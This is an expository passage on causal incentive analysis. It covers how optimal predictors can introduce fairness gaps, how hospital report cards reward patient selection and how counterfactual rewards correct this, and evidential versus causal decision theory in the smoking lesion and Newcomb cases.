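The two terms on the right are the extent to which separation fails and the extent to which sufficiency fails. By this measure, squared error is no better than zero-one loss in the hiring example. Predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 identify the degree as surely as 1 and 0 do, so either pair carries about 0.28 bits of information about gender, whereas the test results carry about 0.0001 bits. Squared error shrinks the gap but doesn't remove the dependence, and the gap returns to 0.6 if an employer invites the half of applicants with the higher predictions.

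### What the graph must contain

A feature is an observation that the predictor uses as input. Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph admits an incentive for introduced total variation exactly when some requisite feature is d-connected to the attribute. If there is no such feature, then by the argument of the previous section, some optimal predictor ignores everything associated with the attribute, so its gap is zero.

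To prove the converse, they construct a model for every graph that meets the condition. The standard completeness theorem for d-separation does not provide these models, because it allows any distribution for every variable, and here the prediction has to be optimal. When a directed path runs from the feature to the label, the construction resembles the hiring test. The attribute and the feature copy the same source, and the label is 1 with probability 0.51 or 0.49, depending on the feature. Under zero-one loss, the prediction differs by 1 between the groups, while the average label differs by 0.02.

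When the feature and the label instead share a cause S, the construction makes the feature informative about one group only. Let S be 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, let the label equal S, and let the feature be A × S. For people with A = 1, the predictor can read off S and is always right. For people with A = 0 the feature is always 0, so the best guess is always 1. The labels average 0.2 in both groups, but the predictions average 0.2 in one and 1 in the other. Labels that treat both groups alike can thus force a gap of 0.8. The remaining cases adapt these two constructions. (In one of them the proof gives the gap in labels as 0.75 when it is 0.5, but the conclusion still holds.)

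The open path between attribute and feature need not be directed, so a common cause is enough. Suppose the model in the religion example predicts whether applicants will pass a test that 51% of northerners and 49% of southerners pass. By the same arithmetic as for the hiring test, zero-one loss turns a gap of 0.012 between the pass rates of Catholics and others into a gap of 0.6 between their predictions. The whole gap is spurious, and there is still no response incentive on religion.

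### Losses that reward predicting the mean

Under squared error it is optimal to predict the expected label given the features. Cross-entropy, another common loss, has the same property. For losses of this kind Ashurst and colleagues prove a stricter condition. The graph admits the incentive only if, in addition, the attribute is not itself a feature and is d-connected to the loss given the features. In other words, the predictor must lack the attribute and have a possible use for it. Otherwise the attribute adds nothing to the features, and

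E[Ŷ | a] = E[E[Y | features] | a] = E[E[Y | features, a] | a] = E[Y | a]

Each group's average prediction then equals its average label. Ashurst and colleagues prove only that the extra condition is necessary, so some graphs that meet it might not admit the incentive.

Their second example meets it. A model uses an initial music test to predict who will pass a final test at the end of a course:

gender → initial test ← aptitude → final test

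Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. The final test is unbiased because 95% of people with high aptitude and 5% of people with low aptitude pass it, regardless of gender. Men and women therefore pass it equally often. The initial test is biased because all men with high aptitude pass it, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Among people with low aptitude, 5% of both men and women pass the initial test. The table shows the best predictions under squared error.

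| | Without gender | With gender |
|---|---|---|
| Man who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Man who failed | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Woman who failed | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Average for women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

(Two entries in the printed table, 0.703 and 0.01, do not follow from the stated probabilities. They should be 0.905 and 0.05.)

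A man who fails the initial test certainly has low aptitude, whereas a woman who fails may be one of the talented women that the test missed. A model without the applicant's gender gives both the same prediction, which is too high for the man and too low for the woman. Hiding gender, which many people consider fair, therefore creates a gap of 0.04, although the labels have none. If the model is given the applicant's gender, it can correct for the test's bias, and the gap closes.

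The correction lowers some people's predictions. Ashurst and colleagues mention the women who passed the initial test, whose prediction drops from 0.905 to 0.903. The prediction for men who failed drops far more, by 0.045, though their new prediction is the accurate one.

The average gap is zero because two causal effects cancel out. If men kept their initial test results but the model scored them as women, their average prediction would rise from 0.5 to 0.538. Women therefore have a direct advantage of 0.038, and they lose the same amount through the biased test.

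Adding the attribute works only while the predictions remain probabilities. If the school needs a yes or no and uses a threshold of 0.5, everyone who passed the initial test gets a yes and everyone who failed gets a no, with or without gender as a feature, so the gap is 0.05. Ashurst and colleagues point out that the school could instead accept each person with the predicted probability, which preserves equal averages but leaves individual cases to chance.

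Thresholds matter in trained systems too. In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), changing only the threshold reduced an image model's measured bias amplification from 0.040 to 0.001.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, study how thresholding a score changes the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity. They write the thresholded prediction as the original score plus a rounding term, and divide the disparity in each into these three parts. If the score is the expected label given the attribute, the common causes and the mediators, then each part of its disparity equals the corresponding part for the label, because under their assumptions the formulas for these parts depend on the label only through that expected value. Any disparity the thresholded prediction adds to a part must then come from rounding. In their simplest case, an employer has hired 49% of women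 and 51% of men, and a model that rounds these rates selects every man and no woman.

### How a spurious association becomes a causal effect

In the third example from Ashurst and colleagues, an association with no causal part gives every optimal predictor a causal effect. A model is trained with squared error to imitate the scores that human reviewers give to resumes. It sees each applicant's degree but not their gender. Maths and statistics degrees are equally valuable, and reviewers award 5 points for either, but they unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians.

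1. Mathematicians average 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 points from the reviewers, and statisticians 4.4. The difference of 1.2 is spurious, because gender influences both the degree and the score. No reviewer would change a score if the applicant had taken the other degree.
2. The model does best by predicting the average score for each degree, so it predicts 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics.
3. The degree is an input to the model, so it now has a causal effect on the prediction. If a woman had studied maths instead of statistics, the reviewers would still give her 4 points, but the model's prediction would be 1.2 points higher.
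4. Gender influences the degree. With equal numbers of men and women, 80% of men have a maths degree and only 20% of women. Gender therefore has an effect of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 on the prediction through the degree, where it had none on the reviewers' scores.

Ashurst and colleagues measure this with path-specific effects, which change the attribute along chosen paths and leave it at a baseline value along all others. The *path-specific introduced effect* is the effect on the prediction minus the effect on the label, here 0.72 − 0 = 0.72. The introduced total variation does not show this effect. The reviewers' scores differ by 2 points between men and women and the predictions by only 0.72, so the introduced total variation is 0.72 − 2 = −1.28, which looks like an improvement.

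An auditor who considered degrees a legitimate basis for hiring might approve the path gender → degree → prediction. People have labelled paths as fair or unfair since at least a 1975 analysis of admissions at Berkeley, which treated a direct effect of gender as unfair and an effect through the choice of department as fair. In the resume example, the degree path transmits the reviewers' prejudice, even though it looks legitimate. Ashurst and colleagues warn that methods for removing an unfair path from a model can also move its effect onto an approved path.

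The model can penalize statisticians even if the reviewers are unbiased. Suppose the reviewers reward only coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among men. If the model's inputs don't include coding experience, it will still use the degree as a stand-in and mark statisticians down. In this version, adding each applicant's coding experience to the inputs would make the degree nonrequisite and remove the incentive.

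In the original version, though, a model given gender as an input would predict 6 for every man and 4 for every woman, whatever their degree. Both introduced measures would be zero, but the gap between predictions for men and women would grow from 0.72 to 2. Adding the attribute keeps a predictor faithful to its labels, so its predictions are only as good as those labels.

A graph admits a path-specific introduced effect exactly when one of the chosen paths is directed and reaches the prediction through a requisite feature. This is the response incentive criterion restricted to the chosen paths, an extension that Everitt and colleagues had left to future work. A common cause alone is enough for a graph to admit introduced total variation, but not a path-specific introduced effect. For most choices of paths, it is not known whether losses that reward predicting the mean require a stricter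 condition.

### Random models

Ashurst and colleagues tested how common the incentive is when a graph admits it. They generated 1,000 random six-node models that met the first criterion and another 1,000 that met the stricter one. Introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the first set, which used zero-one loss, and in 16% of the second, which used a loss that rewards predicting the mean. Changing the number of nodes or the density of arrows made little difference.

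These results show that the incentive does not depend on finely tuned numbers. They do not show how often it arises in hiring or lending, because the arrows and probabilities were drawn at random, unlike those of a real hiring system. The threshold of 0.01 is also low, smaller than the gap in the labels of the hiring test. The two percentages do not measure the benefit of changing the loss, because they come from different sets of graphs, and graphs that meet only the first criterion have no incentive under the second kind of loss.

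### Which parts count as unfair

Association-based measures mix direct, indirect and spurious effects, as *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) notes, and researchers who separate them still disagree about which ones matter. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) works with a strict criterion, causal statistical parity, which requires all three to be zero. At the other extreme, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) reports the view that discrimination by race, direct or indirect, is objectionable only if race *causes* worse treatment, so that spurious effects never count.

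The religion example challenges the causal view. In that view's defence, a Catholic and a Protestant from the same school get the same prediction, so it is hard to say that the model treats anyone worse because of their religion. But under zero-one loss, the gap between the religions' predicted results is fifty times the gap in their actual results. People in the group with the worse predictions can reasonably complain about the exaggeration, whether or not their religion caused it.

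The causal view also requires people to agree on a graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) studies the effect of race on a score for the risk of reoffending, and treats birthplace as a confounder, so disparities through birthplace are spurious. Someone who thinks that a family's race determined where it could live would instead draw the arrow from race to birthplace, which would make the same disparities indirect. *Causal Humility* (2026) warns that causal claims about fairness depend more on a valid model than statistical claims do. The causal test also asks how a person would have been treated if only their race had been different, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* points out that it is hard to say precisely what that means.

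American law doesn't settle the matter. Plecko and Bareinboim interpret its rule against disparate treatment as a ban on direct effects. The rule against disparate impact can cover all three parts, but it allows an employer to defend a practice as a business necessity. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two versions of this defence for a permitted path. In the weak version, the attribute may affect the score along that path exactly as much as it affects the true outcome, and rounding must not add to the effect. The strong version also permits whatever rounding adds. The gap of 0.6 in the hiring test would pass the strong version but not the weak one. The penalty on statisticians fails both, because the attribute has no effect on the reviewers' scores through the degree.

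Plecko and Bareinboim imagine a court that permits indirect and spurious effects in the Broward County reoffending scores. The company's score would still break the court's rules, because race has a significant direct effect on the score but no detectable direct effect on actual reoffending.

People also disagree about how much a business necessity can excuse. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes readings ranging from a broad one, on which any policy that raises profits is necessary, to narrower ones, including one on which a firm must bear modest costs. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) cite surveys of 2,157 online workers, who judged whether a variable was fair to use mostly by whether it improved accuracy. Regoli and colleagues object that if every predictive variable is acceptable, hardly any indirect discrimination is left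 to forbid. The resume example supports their objection, because using the degree cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.64 even though the degree has no bearing on how good an applicant is.

The same example shows how measuring the price of fairness can mislead. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) defines this price as the increase in squared error when a predictor may have no direct or indirect effects. A model with access to gender could match the reviewers perfectly, while a fair one would give everyone 5 and have an error of 1, all of it because the fair model does not reproduce the reviewers' prejudice.

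Auditors of hiring systems now try to separate legitimate indirect effects from discriminatory ones. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tests eight language and vision-language models on about 60,800 synthetic resumes that follow American population statistics. It separates an attribute's effect through education and work experience, which it links to business necessity, from its effect through name and address, which it calls redlining. The paper reports five patterns of discrimination that overall disparities do not reveal, and adds that the moral reading of each path depends on its legal and social context. Its measures start from the total effect, which excludes anything spurious. They also use only the models' scores, without comparing them to how well people would do the job, so they cannot show whether a model rewards education appropriately or exaggerates its importance, as with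 the penalty on statisticians.

People who agree that an indirect effect is unfair may still disagree about how to correct it. Regoli and colleagues ask whether direct discrimination is acceptable to prevent indirect discrimination, and find no consensus. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer may take race-based action to avoid a disparate impact only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for one. The correction in the music test raises this problem because it gives men and women different predictions for the same result. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) suggests judging such differences by their consequences, so that a direct effect on medical treatment, for example, may not be discriminatory if it benefits the patient. But the correction in the music test helps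 the women who failed the initial test and harms the men who failed it, so applying this standard still requires deciding whose outcome counts.

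## Performance measures that reward selection

The results on incentives so far assume that the utility in each case depends only on what happens in that case. Many performance measures violate this assumption. For example, if a health agency scores a hospital by the survival rate of the patients it treats, the score depends on whom the hospital chooses to treat.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are healthy and have a 95% chance of survival, and the other half are sick and have a 30% chance. The hospital can tell them apart, and it offers a treatment that has no effect. If it treats everybody, or a random sample, 62.5% of its treated patients survive. If it treats only the healthy, 95% of treated patients survive, which is the highest average any policy can achieve, compared with 30% of untreated patients. This 65-point gap is wholly spurious, because the treatment doesn't affect survival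 in any context.

Every policy that maximises this average produces a gap, so the gap is incentivised. The size of the gap can vary, because treating only some of the healthy patients also gives an average of 95%. The untreated group then includes some healthy patients, which shrinks the gap, though never below 0.325. If the agency rewarded the gap itself, as a naive estimate of the treatment's benefit, the only optimal policy would be to treat all healthy patients and no sick patients.

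Earlier we saw that if a decision has no effect on utility in any context, every policy is optimal. That result does not carry over from utility to survival here, because the hospital's score is not an expected utility. With Y for survival, the score is

E[Y | D = 1] = E[DY] / P(D = 1)

A causal influence diagram fixes the function of every node except the decision in advance, and that function can use only the values of variables in the case at hand. Representing the measure with a utility node whose value is DY / P(D = 1) would violate this assumption, because P(D = 1) is a property of the policy, so the node's function would change whenever the policy did.

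If a hospital tosses a coin for each patient to choose between two policies, its expected utility must be halfway between those of the two policies. Treating everyone scores 0.625 and treating only the healthy scores 0.95, so the halfway point is 0.7875. But a hospital that tosses a coin between these two policies treats all of the healthy and half of the sick, and scores 0.55/0.75, or about 0.733. So no utility that depends on one patient at a time can produce these three scores.

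As with the forecasting contest, we can restore a standard diagram by treating the whole year as one decision and the year's average as its utility. The decision then does affect utility, because it determines whose survival counts.

### Paying for each patient

Now suppose that the agency pays the hospital 1 for each treated patient who survives and charges it 1 for each treated patient who dies. The payment depends on one patient at a time, so the problem is a standard causal influence diagram again:

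condition → treatment → payment ← survival ← condition

Treating a healthy patient earns the hospital 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average, treating a sick one earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and leaving a patient untreated earns nothing. The only optimal policy is therefore to treat every healthy patient and no sick ones. The hospital has an instrumental control incentive on the payment but not on survival. The 0.65 gap in survival arises the same way as the association between umbrellas and rain.

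This policy earns 0.45 per patient. Treating a random half of the patients would earn 0.125, and the other 0.325 comes from selection.

The hospital gains from selecting patients only if the penalty for a death is high enough. If the penalty is below 3/7, or about 0.43, the hospital also gains from treating the sick, so it treats everyone. A score based on average survival has no such penalty to adjust, and treating any patient with a below-average chance of survival lowers the score.

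### Report cards for heart surgery

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied what happened when the states of New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for patients' risk. New York began in December 1990 and Pennsylvania in November 1992.

The researchers used Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in these states with trends elsewhere. They followed both bypass patients and heart attack patients. A bypass is usually elective, so hospitals can choose whom to operate on. Heart attack patients arrive as emergencies, so hospitals have little choice about admitting them. Following them therefore showed what happened to people who might have needed surgery, whether or not they got it. The researchers measured each patient's prior illness by hospital use in the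 previous year.

After the report cards, prior illness among bypass patients fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states, while heart attack patients were no healthier than before. Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, but deaths within a year among all heart attack patients rose by 0.45 points from a base of 33%, an increase of borderline statistical significance.

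The sicker heart attack patients, those who had been in hospital during the previous year, fared worst. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 9.4%. They received fewer angioplasties (another way to treat blocked arteries) and no more bypasses than before, while healthier patients received more bypasses. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run, although they also found a benefit in that sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals.

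Later studies dispute how much selection took place. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first flagged a hospital for high mortality, the hospital performed about five fewer bypasses a month, a drop of 10%. The decline was among low-risk patients, which suggests that patients or their doctors were avoiding the hospital, rather than that the hospital was turning away risky patients. Risk-adjusted mortality at flagged hospitals also fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before the flag.

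Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, since hospitals are flagged after a bad period. The comparison counts against the idea that the worst hospitals shed their sickest patients, but it cannot detect a shift away from sick patients at every hospital in the state, such as the one Dranove and colleagues found.

In *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?*, Chen and Meinecke (2012) studied Pennsylvania from 1990 to 1992, when hospitals already had a reason to select patients but patients could not yet see the report cards. The report-card scheme reduced mortality among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points, which they interpret as evidence that hospitals neither improved their surgery nor selected patients. Dranove and colleagues date Pennsylvania's response from 1993, after publication, so both findings could be true.

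*Why are health care report cards so bad (good)?* (Chen, 2011) presents a model in which report cards reveal quality without leading providers to select patients, if all providers face the same mix of patients. If the mix differs, a good provider may have to turn patients away to prove its quality.

There is also evidence of caution outside bypass surgery. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock* examines patients whose hearts suddenly cannot pump enough blood. In states with public reporting, these patients received mechanical support less often and more of them died in hospital, although the difference in deaths was not significant among those with a heart attack. A narrative review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, links public reporting to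 both modest improvements in some outcomes and avoidance of high-risk cases. The review did not formally assess the studies for bias, so it doesn't establish which effect is larger.

### Subtracting the untreated outcome

Selection does the most harm when the treatment works for some patients and not for others. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) models an agency that chooses a reward and a hospital that responds with whichever treatment policy maximises it. To compare the rewards in the paper, suppose a hospital has equal numbers of three kinds of patient.

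| Illness | Survival if untreated | Survival if treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Severe | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Each reward leads the hospital to treat different patients. "Gain" here means a treated patient's outcome minus an estimate of the outcome without treatment.

| Reward | Whom the hospital treats | Lives saved per 300 patients |
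|---|---|---|
| Average survival among the treated | Mild | −2 |
| Pay 1 per treated survivor, charge 1 per treated death | Mild and moderate | 8 |
| Average gain among the treated | Severe | 15 |
| Total gain among the treated | Moderate and severe | 25 |

The average gain leads the hospital to treat only the patients who benefit most, because anyone else would lower the average. The total gain corrects this. If m(x) is the agency's estimate of untreated survival for patients with characteristics x, the reward for each treated patient is

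Y − m(x)

On average, this reward equals the treatment's effect on such patients, so the hospital gains by treating exactly the patients the treatment helps. A path-specific objective would reward only part of that effect. The reward again depends on one patient at a time and fits a standard causal influence diagram. In the useless-treatment example, it averages zero for every patient, so all policies have the same expected reward and the hospital has no incentive to select patients.

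Wang and colleagues measure each reward by its regret, the welfare lost compared with the best available policy. They prove that rewarding average survival can lead to unlimited regret, that the regret from rewarding the average gain cannot exceed the whole benefit available, and that rewarding the total gain leads to zero regret even when the hospital has limited capacity. They also prove that any reward that does not depend on untreated outcomes has unlimited regret, unless it always leads the hospital to treat nobody.

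The zero-regret result assumes that m(x) is correct on average for every x. It also assumes that the hospital knows how well each kind of patient does with and without treatment, and that it cares only about its expected reward. The model has no separate treatment costs.

The total gain is unsuitable for ranking hospitals because it favours large hospitals and those whose patients are easier to help. Wang and colleagues show that the agency can multiply each patient's reward by any positive weight based on x without changing whom the hospital should treat. The agency can therefore choose weights that make every hospital's patients resemble the same reference population.

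### When the hospital knows more than the agency

Suppose the agency in the useless-treatment example cannot see who is healthy. It estimates untreated survival at 0.625 for everyone, which is correct on average. Treating a healthy patient then earns 0.325 and treating a sick one loses 0.325, so the hospital goes back to treating only the healthy. In the three-group example, an agency that could not see how ill each patient was would subtract about 0.617 from every outcome. The hospital would treat the mild and moderate cases, saving 8 lives instead of 25.

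Wang and colleagues bound this loss in terms of γ, the average distance between the agency's estimate of untreated survival and the true value, which the hospital knows. Regret per patient is at most 2γ, and they construct cases where it is almost γ. In the three-group example, γ is about 0.22, so the bound is 133 lives per 300 patients, while the actual loss is 17.

The problem is worse if the agency estimates untreated survival from the hospital's own untreated patients. When the hospital treats all the healthy patients, only the sick remain untreated, and the estimate falls to 0.3. Each treated patient then earns the hospital 0.65 on average, which is the entire spurious gap. Because the policy now changes the estimate, a standard diagram again cannot represent the reward. Wang and colleagues can still bound the regret, but only with a stricter limit on how much patients who look alike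 to the agency can differ.

They also tested the rewards on data from 7,264 stroke patients, using a fitted model of how each patient would do with and without the drug heparin. With full information, rewarding the total gain produced an average benefit of 0.025 on an outcome scale from −4 to 3. The average was −0.049 when the agency knew nothing about individual patients, which is worse than giving nobody heparin, and −0.064 when it knew their age and sex. More information can therefore make the measure worse if the information is still incomplete, although regret fell considerably once the agency knew somewhat less than half of the recorded characteristics.

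### Risk adjustment

Risk adjustment is the usual practical response to selection. Cutler and colleagues, following New York's approach, use each bypass patient's recorded clinical conditions to predict their chance of dying. They divide a hospital's actual death rate by its predicted rate and multiply by the state average. If the prediction accounts for which patients are healthy, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths in the useless-treatment example is 1 under every policy, so the hospital has no reason to select patients.

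This works only if the hospital knows nothing relevant that the model omits. Suppose that a treatment has no effect, that half of the sick survive with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.1, and that only the hospital can tell the two groups apart. The model predicts a death rate of 0.7 for both. If the hospital treats only the group more likely to survive, its ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, so it appears to prevent 29% of expected deaths. Dranove and colleagues expect doctors to know relevant facts about their patients that even the most detailed database lacks.

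The model can also misestimate risk for the patients it does distinguish. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* warns that if a model underestimates the danger in high-risk cases, a cardiologist who accepts them will appear to underperform and will want to avoid them. It cites an analysis in which EuroSCORE II, a model for heart surgery, predicted poorly for emergency operations. Hospitals also supply the data. Healthcare Economist's *Are high quality cardiac surgeons less likely to operate on high risk patients* (2007) discusses a finding that good surgeons in New York do treat high-risk patients, but cautions that they may only be recording more of their patients as high-risk.

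Surgeons and hospitals can benefit from selecting patients even when the predicted outcomes are accurate on average. Dranove and colleagues point out that a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, so a cautious surgeon may avoid patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. A weak hospital may also avoid sick patients because its results with healthy ones are almost as good as a strong hospital's.

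Risk adjustment also differs from subtracting the untreated outcome, because it compares patients with others who had the same operation. If all hospitals were equally skilled, every patient in the three-group example would have a ratio of 1. A hospital would then have no reason to avoid severely ill patients, but also no reason to stop operating on mildly ill patients, whom the operation harms.

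Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. In the useless-treatment example, survival among all patients is 62.5% whatever the hospital does, and in the three-group example it is highest when the hospital treats the moderate and severe cases. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that hospitals there changed whom they treated. This approach works only if the agency can track untreated patients and hospitals cannot choose who is counted, a condition that heart attacks meet better than most illnesses.

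## Agents that treat association as a reason to act

An agent in a standard causal influence diagram compares decisions within a single context, where any association between its decision and its utility is causal. That holds under three assumptions: the decision and the outcome share no cause that the agent doesn't observe, the agent knows how each variable depends on the others, and those dependencies stay the same whichever policy the agent adopts. If any of these fails, the agent may choose an act because it is associated with high utility, even though the act doesn't cause that utility.

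### Two formulas for expected utility

Under evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, an agent evaluates an act as a piece of news and asks how good the world probably is, given that it acts this way. Under causal decision theory, it asks only what the act would bring about. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express this as the difference between seeing and setting. With c for the context, the evidential value V and the causal value C of a decision d are

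V(d) = E[U | D = d, c]

C(d) = E[U | do(D = d), c]

Philosophers usually write the formulas in terms of states of the world. In the notation of Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, slightly condensed, they are

V(d) = Σ P(s | d) u(s, d)

C(d) = Σ P(s) u(s, d)

where the sums run over states s. The causal formula can use the plain probability P(s) because David Lewis, whose version Huttegger follows, defines a state as a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on its act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the choice as one between auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, and efficacious acts, which produce one.

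The difference V(d) − C(d) is the experimental spurious effect of d on utility. With two possible decisions, the evidential agent acts on the total variation and the causal agent acts on the total effect. They choose differently only when the spurious part is large enough to reverse the sign of the total effect. In a standard diagram, the spurious part is zero once the context is fixed, so the two theories agree.

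### The smoking lesion

The best-known example of disagreement drops the assumption about hidden common causes. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both smoking and cancer by separate routes:

smoking ← gene → cancer

A person who would enjoy smoking decides whether to smoke without knowing whether they have the gene. No standard influence diagram has this structure, because the person does not observe the gene.

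Suppose half of people carry the gene, and 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke. Whether or not they smoke, carriers have a 30% chance of cancer and non-carriers have a 5% chance. Smoking adds 1 to utility and cancer subtracts 100.

| | Evidential formula | Causal formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer if smoking | 25% | 17.5% |
| Chance of cancer if abstaining | 10% | 17.5% |
| Value of smoking | −24 | −16.5 |
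| Value of abstaining | −10 | −17.5 |

The total variation in utility is −14, the sum of a total effect of 1 and a spurious part of −15. The evidential formula includes the −15, which favors abstaining, and the causal formula leaves it out.

If everyone followed the evidential advice and abstained, just as many people would carry the gene and get cancer, but nobody would have the pleasure of smoking. Average utility would be −17.5, compared with −16.5 if everyone smoked. Most philosophers therefore regard abstaining as a mistake. Many evidentialists agree, but deny that their theory recommends it.

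### The tickle defence

Their argument is called the tickle defence, after the inner sign of the gene, or "tickle", that a person might feel before acting. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the argument in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Schwarz doubts the defence, which Ahmed accepts.

1. The gene makes people smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke.
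2. The person knows whether they have the urge.
3. Once they know this, smoking is no further evidence about the gene, because the gene influences smoking only through the urge.
4. Smoking is then no further evidence about cancer either, so the evidential formula favours smoking.

To add the urge to the example, suppose that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers have it. If 87.5% of people with the urge smoke and 12.5% of the others do, the smoking rates are the same as before. A person with the urge has a 90% chance of carrying the gene, and so a 27.5% chance of cancer, whether they smoke or not. Smoking is worth −26.5 to them and abstaining −27.5. For a person without the urge, the chance of cancer is 7.5%, so smoking is worth −6.5 and abstaining −7.5. Under the evidential formula, smoking is now better in both cases by 1, which is the total effect.

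In an influence diagram, the urge is now an observation, and it blocks the back-door path smoking ← urge ← gene → cancer.

Ellery Eells gave a more general version, which Huttegger reports. Eells replaces the urge with a "metatickle", the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. He assumes that a common cause influences a rational person's act only by shaping those beliefs and desires, and that the agent believes this and knows what its beliefs and desires are. The act then gives the agent no further evidence about the common cause, whatever that cause is.

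### How well agents know themselves

Lewis objected that this argument works only for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge. Someone who has other influences on their choices, or who cannot tell how strong their desires are, still faces the problem and needs advice. Huttegger replies that every decision theory is demanding to use. A causal decision theorist, for example, has to weigh every relevant hypothesis about causes. Huttegger thinks the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories.

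Bas van Fraassen objects to the first premise. The gene might affect whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking, in which case knowing one's desires would not remove the association. Ahmed answers that such a person really chooses between not smoking and *trying* to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so the evidential formula recommends trying. Schwarz finds this answer convincing.

Schwarz is more worried about the second premise. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility given its beliefs and desires, and an agent can do that reliably without knowing what those beliefs and desires are. He imagines a gene that causes a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Non-carriers have at most a weak desire to smoke. One non-carrier does not know whether they have the gene.

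Using the earlier cancer risks, suppose that carriers always smoke and non-carriers follow the evidential formula. If the non-carriers abstain, every abstainer has a 5% chance of cancer and every smoker has a 30% chance. The formula then gives a non-carrier a value of −5 for abstaining and −29 for smoking. Non-carriers therefore abstain, which maintains the correlation between smoking and cancer.

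Ahmed's argument requires less self-knowledge. Suppose the person knows that smoking would be bad news, and that if they refrain it will be for that reason. Refraining then shows only that they follow the evidential formula, which is no evidence about the gene, so smoking would not be bad news after all. The argument does not apply to Schwarz's case because his non-carrier does not know whether smoking is bad news.

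Schwarz is not fully convinced that his own case is coherent. The agent must act as the formula recommends without doing the calculation, because anyone who wrote down how much they wanted to smoke would see that the desire was weak and conclude that they lacked the gene. The case is therefore more of a problem for agents that behave as if they maximised evidential value than for agents that calculate it.

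Brian Skyrms questioned whether deliberation would lead an agent to the self-knowledge that Eells assumes. He used Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, but taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains the $1 million.

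In Skyrms's model, an agent gradually becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. The closer it comes to certainty about its choice, the less evidence the choice gives about the million. As an undecided agent starts to lean towards one box, this evidence weakens until taking one box raises the probability of the million by only 0.001. That increase is worth $1,000, so the two acts have equal value and deliberation stops. The agent ends up almost, but not completely, sure that it will take one box, whereas causal decision theory recommends taking both.

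Huttegger changes one assumption, so that his agent keeps learning about its own attitudes even while the two acts are tied. This further weakens the evidence its choice gives about the prediction. The advantage of one-boxing then falls below $1,000, and the agent becomes certain to take both boxes. This result depends heavily on the assumption that deliberation tends to remove the correlation, and Huttegger accepts that the assumption may fail. An agent might believe that the predictor knows something about how it chooses that introspection would never reveal. He describes such an agent as not acting with integrity, since it expects something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule to influence what it does. That description doesn't rule out such an agent, which may still take one box.

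Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour propose that everyone should use the evidential formula, and that the two sides disagree about whether an act counts as an intervention. As Schwarz explains it, people in a drug trial who take a drug because somebody pays them have a reason unrelated to their general concern for their health. That concern would otherwise confound the comparison. An agent that believes its own choice has a similarly independent source will find no spurious association in it. In the smoking example, such an agent denies that the 80% and 20% smoking rates apply to the choice it is about to make.

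### Using an inclination as an observation

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) studies a problem in which neither formula helps until the agent considers its own inclination. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. In this version, a casino has two machines whose payout rates depend on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, and gamblers don't know that either affects the payouts.

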